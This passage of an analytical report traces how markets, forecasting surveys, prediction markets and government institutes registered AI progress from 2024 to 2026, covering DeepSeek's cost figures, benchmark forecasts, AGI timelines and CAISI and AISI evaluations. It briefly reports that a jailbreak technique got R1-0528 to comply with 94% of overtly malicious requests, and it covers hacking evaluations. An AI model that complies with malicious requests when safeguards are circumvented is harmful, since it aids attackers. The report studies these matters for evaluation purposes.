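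The correction also appeared in places that few investors followed. Surface Area describes a week in which people on X and in specialist newsletters had already discussed what DeepSeek actually spent and how it built the model. Weisenthal brought the issue to a financial audience on 22 January, but Bloomberg did not run another article with DeepSeek in the headline for five days. The mood on social media changed over the weekend, and the major outlets took up the story on Monday as prices were falling.

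Specialists also did not expect that they would need to explain the figure. Stratechery's author had written about R1 but admitted six days later to having "totally failed to anticipate" the broader implications. To someone who already knew about V2 and V3, R1's low cost was a technical detail. DeepSeek's caveat was also less memorable than its figure, because DeepSeek warned that $5.576 million was incomplete but gave no total to use instead. The best-known estimate of the total, SemiAnalysis's $500 million, spread only after the fall had begun. The Financial Times carried it, according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*.

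But better communication might not have prevented the fall, because investors had other reasons to sell. R1 showed that a Chinese company could come close to OpenAI despite export controls, and that anyone could run a strong reasoning model without paying OpenAI. DeepSeek charged about $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin, which would still worry anyone who had invested expecting such margins to last.

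The low cost of the final training run is some bad news for the leading labs, even to an investor who knows exactly what the figure excludes. If most of the labs' spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can skip much of it. Denain and Wu make this point, though their data on three companies neither confirm nor refute it.

The case for selling Nvidia was weaker. It depended on cheaper training reducing demand for chips, and Amodei argued that companies use efficiency gains to train better models. He called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. Patel and colleagues reported that demand for DeepSeek's models was already raising the prices of H100s and H200s. Vietnam Star reported that Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. That fits Amodei's argument, but many other things affected demand for chips that year, and the later recovery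 can't show what a reasonable investor should have believed in January.

Vietnam Star also quotes Gartner analyst Haritha Khandabattu, who said R1 had changed beliefs about both the cost of frontier models and China's competitiveness. Nobody has separated the effects of these two changes in belief. The misreading of the $5.576 million figure probably made the fall worse, but no available evidence shows by how much.

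The same confusion returned in September, although DeepSeek was by then famous and it was not a holiday period. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* presented $294,000 as the cost of training the model, although that figure covered only the step from V3 to R1. CTV News, carrying a Reuters report, compared it with the more than $100 million that Sam Altman had said OpenAI spent on "foundational model training", a stage that the $294,000 excludes.

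Other coverage handled the figure better. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that it excluded the cost of V3, the base model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* added the roughly $6 million for V3 in the body of the article, but its subheading still said that DeepSeek had "made the market-shaking LLM for $300,000".

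## How forecasts made around o3's announcement turned out

Several hundred people predicted what AI would achieve in 2025 in a survey that opened on 30 November 2024 and closed on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, so the answers include forecasts from before and after the announcement.

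### Who answered the AI Digest survey

Binksmith and colleagues had 421 respondents after filtering the data. They promoted the survey on X, on a mailing list and through their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers also shared their forecasts publicly, which may have drawn in their followers. All the questions were optional, and the number of answers ranged from 380 on RE-Bench to 317 on company revenue.

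According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are fairly common in the AI safety community but not elsewhere.

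The survey showed respondents the best score so far on each benchmark, and o3 made some of those scores outdated. The organisers updated the FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified figures, but only several weeks after the survey opened. Some respondents still reasoned from the old SWE-bench score of 55%.

Binksmith and colleagues later decided not to count o3's SWE-bench score, because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem and their question allowed only one. Under their rules, the best score at the end of December was 62%.

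### The benchmark forecasts

| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

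Epoch AI concluded that the median forecast was close on every benchmark except Cybench. But the best known OSWorld score at the time was 66.3%, and the later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error on that benchmark. The median was therefore more than 12 points too low on two of the five benchmarks, Cybench and OSWorld.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and found two likely reasons for the Cybench miss. Some people based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed rather than on the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because those might bring more scrutiny.

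The survey's starting figure probably contributed too, because it left out the 45% that the US AI Safety Institute had measured for o1. If respondents had known about that score and predicted the same 27-point rise from it, their median would have been 72%, halfway between their original median and the actual result.

On OSWorld, the cautious forecasters expected models to struggle with images of the screen, but a model can do many of the tasks without using the graphical interface. The final score matched the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved on the original tasks. This comparison is loose because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, and about a tenth of them depend on live web data.

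SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark where the median forecast was too high. Respondents argued that coding suits reasoning models, that companies train hard for this particular test, and that scores tend to rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI considered these arguments broadly right and was slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. Flawed problems probably don't explain it, since only 5% to 10% of the problems seem to contain errors, and the models in Epoch AI's own tests had between them solved 87%.

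The RE-Bench forecast almost matched the outcome, but the outcome is approximate. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which METR tested on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had scored Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks, probably because they had not checked the highest possible score.

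Some respondents gave a single number and also a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the result, compared with 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, so respondents as a group were not badly overconfident on the benchmarks. They did much worse on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

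### Revenue and risk levels

Survey respondents forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that OpenAI alone projected $11.6 billion of revenue for all of 2025, so the median allowed for little revenue from the other two companies or growth during the year.

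Epoch AI considered whether people had misread the question as asking for the year's total revenue. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were too vague to classify. A better explanation is that the starting figure of $4.7 billion was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure had risen to about $6.4 billion by December.

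The revenue forecasts would have been too low even with the right starting figure. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. The respondents expected AI to advance very quickly, yet they underestimated how fast customers would start paying for it. They overestimated public concern, forecasting that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

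Four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were before it added safeguards:

| Risk | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unresolved |

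OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under this framework in April 2025 and changed how it tracked weapons risks. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved too, but Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original standard. Many forecasters had argued that models would not invent new kinds of threat, which Epoch AI thinks was correct. But a model could also reach a high rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and the forecasters were wrong to doubt that models could do this.

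The overall score on these questions depends on that one decision. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The three median probabilities that Epoch AI could grade had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Without the weapons question, the score improves to 0.14. Three questions are too few to show much about anyone's forecasting skill.

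### How the FrontierMath median came out right

The survey's 40% forecast for FrontierMath looked the most accurate, but this was partly luck in when people answered. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30% below the final score before o3 and around 10% above it after o3. If these are percentage points, the medians were roughly 11% and 51%, which fits Binksmith and colleagues' observation that o3's 24% had already beaten the earlier median.

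Forecasts submitted by 19 December had a median of less than a third of the actual score, while the median of those submitted from 21 December onward was about ten points too high. Combining the two groups gave a closer median of 40%.

Other forecasters made higher predictions after o3. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7% in February 2025, based on only 15 people. They gave a 75% chance of a score above 52%, but the actual score was lower.

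People could also bet on the result at Manifold, a prediction market. The first version of Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* put every score from 30% to 100% in a single band. After o3 was announced, traders gave that band an 89% chance, which made the market nearly useless, and Manifold opened another with finer bands. In February, the 14 traders in one version of the market gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more.

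These forecasts all seem to be about the same number. The AI Digest survey's community contributed the question to Metaculus, and the Manifold markets were set to resolve according to AI Digest. The forecasts therefore probably differ because of who answered and when, rather than because of different rules.

The February forecasts look like an over-correction, and Epoch AI's analyst reports making the same mistake. In May 2025, the analyst expected a score clearly above 50% and thought even 75% was reasonable, partly because about three-quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. The analyst later attributed the mistake to reading too much into o3's sudden jump and trusting the difficulty labels, which poorly predicted what models could solve.

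But some of the error may have come from the disputed 24% baseline rather than from overestimating the speed of progress. Going from 24% to 65.7% is a rise of 1.8 in log-odds. The same rise from the 10% that Epoch AI first measured for the released o3 gives 40%, almost exactly the final result. From Epoch AI's later figure of 18.7%, it gives 58%, which is still much too high. So the Metaculus forecasters may have been roughly right about the speed of progress and wrong about the starting point, but only if the lower measurement is the fairer one.

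Forecasters later overcorrected and guessed too low. In about October 2025, when the leading score was around 25%, Manifold traders gave a 57% chance to a final score below 35% and only 9% to the 40–45% range, where it ended up. Epoch AI allowed more tokens from November, which may explain some of the late rise. The Metaculus forecast eventually reached 42.4%, with 22 forecasters.

### How much foresight the medians show

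Anyone who answered after 20 December had already seen much of the year's progress. The revised survey materials already showed more than half of the rise on FrontierMath from before o3 to the end of 2025, and nearly two-thirds of the rise on SWE-bench Verified. These respondents' forecasts were still a useful test of how well they could judge further gains, but not of whether they could have predicted o3.

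Forecasts made before o3's announcement were far too low on FrontierMath. Even people who expected human-level machines within a few years, and who had known about o1 for more than two months, predicted less progress over a whole year than OpenAI announced within three weeks.

Those beliefs also made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the gap could easily be due to chance. People who expect similar scores next year can still disagree about what those scores mean. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it.

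The good medians are therefore weak evidence for the respondents' short timelines. They also don't show what AI researchers in general, or the public, would have predicted, because respondents chose to take part and mostly heard about the survey from sources they already followed. Comparing them with the low forecasts in the 2022 tournament doesn't show that forecasters have improved, because the AI Digest respondents were different people forecasting only one year ahead.

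Scores on the five benchmarks tend to rise together, so the five results are not independent tests of the forecasts. A year of unusually slow or fast progress could have made most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction. The AI Futures Project has repeated the exercise for 2026, announced in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and its results will help to separate skill from luck.

### Predicted dates for general AI

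The new models also changed forecasts about much more distant events. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) has attracted well over a thousand forecasters. To count, a system must pass tests that include conversation, robotics, exam questions and programming. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that this is a lower bar than many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

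| When people forecast | Median date for general AI | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| About late 2024 | January 2032 | 7 years |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 years |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | 8 years |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 years |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | 3.5 years |

The figures for late 2024, February 2025 and December 2026 come from Metaculus. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) gives the figures for the start of 2025 and January 2026, and Longterm Wiki preserves the figure for March 2026.

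The median forecast date for general AI moved 21 months earlier between late 2024 and February 2025, a period that included o3 and R1. The late-2024 figure probably came after o1, so it can't be used to measure o1's effect. Forecasters who expected later dates seem to have changed their views most. The date by which forecasters saw a 75% chance of general AI moved from 2043 to 2038, while the date for a 25% chance moved by only nine months.

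By January 2026, the median had moved back by 43 months to a later date, more than undoing the change. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, offers several reasons. Many people had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also make them good at messier tasks, such as organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. Analysts also came to believe that much of the improvement came from letting models think for longer, and that this would soon become too expensive to extend at the same rate. The article's author is not very confident in this explanation.

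Enthusiasm returned in early 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger coding agents. By December, the Metaculus median was 15 April 2030, just 11 days later than in February 2025. That median is itself a forecast, so it does not prove that the February forecasters were right. But anyone who treated the 2025 retreat as a lasting correction would have had to reverse that view within a year.

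Individual forecasters also may not have changed their minds this much. The number of forecasters on the question grew from 1,437 to about 1,900 over the period, so newcomers may have caused part of the movement. Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with a good record on short-term questions but warn that this doesn't guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events. The question about general AI has no outcome yet, so its forecasts can't be checked.

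### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

Surveys of AI researchers were too infrequent to reflect the arrival of reasoning models. Sarma and colleagues report that Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the 2022 survey. That was still the most recent large survey in early 2026, so the standard figure for expert opinion predated o1. The wording of the question also matters a great deal, since the same survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

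Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the public and a standing panel of experts, including AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Sarma et al., 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

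The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. The panel started too late to show how experts reacted to o1, o3 or R1, but it has an advantage over Metaculus because the institute can ask the same people again. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the panel members stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while Metaculus forecasters moved their dates by years over roughly the same period.

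The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, about 17 years later than the Metaculus estimate at the start of that year. Part of the gap arises because the questions differed. The panel's version requires a commercially available system that can outdo nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Together, the two answers imply a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

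One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks too low. The institute asked the panel to predict the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026, using a stricter standard of 80% success instead of 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year.

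## How governments and their advisers registered the changes

The American and British AI Safety Institutes had an advantage over most forecasters because OpenAI gave them access to o1 before releasing the full model on 5 December 2024. They published their results on 18 December, two days before OpenAI announced o3.

### The joint test of o1

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The two institutes ran their own separate tests and compared o1 with models already available: o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

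| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | US | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

US AISI and UK AISI concluded that o1 was largely on par with the comparison models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography. US AISI also found similar performance on multiple-choice biology questions, while UK AISI did not publish its biology results. Epoch AI's capability index later put o1 about 13 points above the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap few readers would have expected from the institutes' findings.

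The clearest sign of progress was on Cybench, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, compared with 14 each for o1-preview and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. According to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model did. It solved one of those three on all ten attempts, another on three attempts and the last on only one.

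o1's ten-point lead is suggestive but far from conclusive evidence that it was the better model. The standard error on each score was about eight percentage points, so the lead could be noise, but the comparison is more informative than those errors imply because both models faced the same challenges. o1 solved four challenges that Claude failed and failed none that Claude solved. If the two had been equally good, all four differences would have favoured o1 about one time in 16.

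US AISI and UK AISI also noticed that o1 kept solving more challenges as the number of messages grew, after the other models had mostly levelled off. This was probably the most interesting result about what was new in o1, but it doesn't appear in a table of final scores.

Several things could have made o1 look weaker than it was. The early version had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so staff changed the prompts, added ways to recover from errors and ran everything again. They also spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost. UK AISI wrote that it had too little time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities.

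The British apprentice-level comparison is especially shaky. It covers only 13 tasks, and the technical report gives two different scores for o1, 36% in the results section and 46% in the summary. The summary's figure would put o1 level with Claude.

The exercise was also poorly designed for detecting a change in the pace of progress, although the institutes never offered it for that purpose. One of the comparison models, o1-preview, already had the new kind of training, so comparing o1 with it missed part of the improvement. On Cybench, o1's lead over GPT-4o was 17.5 points rather than ten. Measuring the rate of progress would also have required scores for a series of earlier models. The tests left out competition mathematics, where o1 had improved most. This was a sensible choice for institutes concerned with security, but it meant that a big advance in reasoning could look like a routine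 upgrade in their results.

### The International AI Safety Report and its late note

Ninety-six experts finished writing the first full *International AI Safety Report* on 5 December 2024, the day OpenAI released o1. The report already reflected lessons from o1-preview. The interim report in May had not listed inference compute among the drivers of progress. The full report described inference scaling as a new kind of scaling that "might further accelerate capabilities", and credited techniques such as long chains of thought with recent advances in science and programming.

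The experts corrected the omission within 84 days of o1-preview's release, although the public could not read the correction until January. They hardly changed their forecast, and still thought that progress over the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. They projected that some models at the end of 2026 would use roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023's largest models, but made no similar projection for inference.

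o3 arrived too late for the main text, so Yoshua Bengio, the chair, added a note before publication. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI, that many experts had thought was out of reach. Bengio included himself among them. He concluded that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate", and that inference scaling might overcome some earlier limitations.

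Bengio published this reading within six weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which was fast for an international document of this kind. The reading was cautious and would have been hard to prove wrong, because "may remain high or even accelerate" covers two quite different futures. But it was more definite than the main text, because it no longer gave equal weight to a slowdown.

The note also qualified the scores it reported. A chart showed o3 far above earlier models on four benchmarks, but its caption said that some recent models had benefited from better scaffolding and more computation while answering. It added that the chart used o3's announcement date because OpenAI had not released the model. Readers who heeded both caveats would have been less surprised by the lower scores in April.

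Bengio gave R1 a single sentence, using it as evidence that researchers were reducing the cost of running models that think for a long time. He did not mention DeepSeek's training cost, so he avoided the misreading then spreading through the financial press.

Bengio wrote that there was no evidence yet about o3's real-world effects, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new dangers. He asked readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the experts wrote their risk assessments. Markers in the summary referred readers to his note. He also wanted a better understanding of how developers' own use of AI might speed up AI development.

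The experts called the problem this created for governments the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for strong evidence may be left unprepared by a sudden jump in capabilities. o3 was an example, since the first serious evidence about it appeared after the experts had finished assessing the risks.

A note from the chair worked for one model, but it couldn't keep a yearly publication current. In October 2025, Bengio's team issued the first Key Update, a shorter publication between full editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave the reason in the title of an essay that month, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The next full edition followed in February 2026.

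### Washington reacts to R1

American politicians responded to R1 much faster than the official testers did. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell 17%, President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also said a cheaper way of developing AI would be a good thing, so he seems to have accepted the story about DeepSeek's low costs. In February, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices because of security fears rather than any estimate of R1's capabilities.

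In April, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleged in *DeepSeek Unmasked* that DeepSeek had apparently used stolen American technology to build its model, on American chips that companies could not sell to China without an export licence. But DeepSeek said that it had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. A chip could therefore be restricted in 2025 even if DeepSeek had bought it legally.

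This was a separate question from whether V3's final training run had cost $5.6 million. The American government had not yet published its own tests of how good DeepSeek's models were.

### CAISI's first look at DeepSeek

Those tests came on 30 September 2025, 253 days after R1's release. By then the US AI Safety Institute had become CAISI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI tested R1, its May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 against four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

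CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. A table that CAISI published in December 2025, with its evaluation of another Chinese model, shows how much the gap depended on the subject:

| Benchmark | R1 | V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 72.6% | 79.3% | 86.9% |
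| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 25.4% | 54.8% | 63.0% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 16.7% | 40.0% | 73.5% |

R1 scored within three points of GPT-5 on general knowledge but 57 points behind it on hacking. Anyone who judged R1 by exam questions in January would have missed most of that difference, because exam questions don't test whether a model can work through a task with software tools, as Cybench and SWE-bench do.

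The September evaluation didn't establish how close R1 was to the frontier when it came out. GPT-5 was more than six months newer than R1, and the evaluation left out o1, the model DeepSeek claimed to have matched. In December 2024, US AISI had found that o1 succeeded on 34.5% of individual attempts at Cybench, about twice R1's score. R1 may therefore have been further behind o1 on hacking than on mathematics, but CAISI may have used a different set-up in 2025.

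CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. The impression in January that R1 was cheap was accurate, because DeepSeek charged far less for it than OpenAI did for o1, but American companies had since released cheaper models.

The evaluation also tested security. When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The benchmark results were more mixed, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

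### How CAISI arrived at eight months

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and on 1 May CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. This time CAISI gave the lag in months, which required placing Chinese and American models on a single scale.

CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is. Here the models are the students and the individual benchmark tasks are the questions:

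chance of success = sigmoid(capability − difficulty)

CAISI's method resembles the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it fits individual tasks instead of whole benchmark scores and leaves out the slope. It gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so a field with three benchmarks doesn't count for more than a field with one. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

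CAISI then converted capability to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which 400 extra points mean ten times better odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800. Suppose that it has an even chance of solving some task. The other models' scores then imply these chances of solving the same task:

| Model | CAISI score | Odds compared with V4 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 0.75 times | 43% |
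| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 1 | 50% |
| Anthropic Opus 4.6 | 999 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 14 times | 93% |

CAISI estimated how far DeepSeek's V4 lagged behind American models by finding when those models had reached the same level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller lag, because V4 scored roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

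It would be easy to assume that DeepSeek had inflated its scores, but CAISI did not find that. It reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond. The disagreement came mainly from which benchmarks each side used:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
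| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Average of CAISI's six other benchmarks | 92% | 87% | 88% |

On average, V4 scored about 16 points lower than Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's technical report, and slightly higher on the six other benchmarks. Whether the lag is two months or eight therefore depends largely on how much weight those three tests deserve.

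### Objections to the eight-month figure

Two of the three tests are not public. CAISI built PortBench and has kept its tasks secret, while ARC Prize controls the semi-private puzzles. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench or check whether it happens to suit American models. But secrecy also prevents developers from training on the tasks, whereas a model may do well on a famous benchmark partly because its developer trained it for that test.

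V4's lower scores on the non-public tests fit the suspicion that DeepSeek had concentrated on well-known exams, but they don't prove it, because those tests also measure different skills from the public ones. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. The simplest explanation is that V4 was weaker at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles, whether or not the suspicion is correct. However, CAISI ran V4 on only a sample of the hacking challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the full score.

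The public benchmarks were also limited because all three mathematics tests were close to saturated. Every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90% on them, so they could show that V4 was good at competition mathematics but not how far it was from the best. More tests of that kind would have made the gap look smaller without adding much information.

CAISI took several steps to make the comparison fair. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not later pick the ones that made V4 look bad. It ran V4 on chips it rented, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum thinking, and it controlled the scaffolds and token budgets. However, these steps can't show that the benchmarks were a balanced sample of useful work.

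The cost comparison is easier to criticise. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Because the expensive models were excluded, the comparison could not show how much cheaper V4 was than they were. GPT-5.4 mini was a fair match in capability, since its score was within the margin of error of V4's, but it was also the American model most likely to compete on price.

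Even so, V4 was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost across all seven ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, and left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. Since the filter favoured the American model, the finding that V4 was usually cheaper is fairly convincing. It also reversed CAISI's assessment of September 2025, when it had listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings.

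Stanford University's 2026 AI Index also appears to contradict CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind the frontier, because it put the gap between leading American and Chinese models at just 2.7%. Both figures could be right, since the Index's is a percentage gap in scores and CAISI's is a lag in time. On CAISI's six other benchmarks, V4 was only about four points behind GPT-5.5.

CAISI's independence is also open to question, because it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, and its leaders have said so. By October 2026 it had a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's duties evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information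 that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers.

This is a reason to want outside checks, but it doesn't justify dismissing the measurements, because an agency set on flattering American companies would be unlikely to publish the finding that V4 was usually cheaper.

### Other estimates of the gap

The best available check comes from UK AISI, by then called the AI Security Institute, which tested the hacking abilities of V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It used short tasks for particular skills and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps. Clark (2026) quotes the results for one range in *Import AI 465*. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was slightly under seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at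 the frontier for hacking even when it was released.

CAISI (2026) had judged GLM-5.2 more favourably. It rated the model's overall capability as similar to GPT-5.2's and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. These comparisons give the following approximate lags, using the models' release dates:

| Chinese model | Who measured, and what | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
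| V4 Pro | DeepSeek, its chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Official estimates of the gap range from roughly four to eight months, and the gap tends to be larger on longer tasks. Clark suspects that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can look strong but generalise less well to new problems. The British and American institutes work together and share some methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had measured the gap independently.

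GLM-5.2 came out less than two months after V4, but CAISI matched it to an American model about four months newer than the one it matched to V4. This could mean the best Chinese models were catching up, or it could be an accident of when each company released its models. GLM-5.2 also wasn't better than V4 at everything, scoring 42% on PortBench to V4's 44%.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much such results depend on the testing conditions. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. It also tested several American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. This makes sense for measuring capability, but an ordinary user of the American models might see a smaller gap, especially in hacking.

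CAISI had meanwhile become much faster at publishing on new models. It had taken 253 days to publish anything on R1, but took 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, then seven for DeepSeek's V4 and 31 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek and Z.ai made this easier by letting anyone download their models, so CAISI could test them on its own servers without asking for access.

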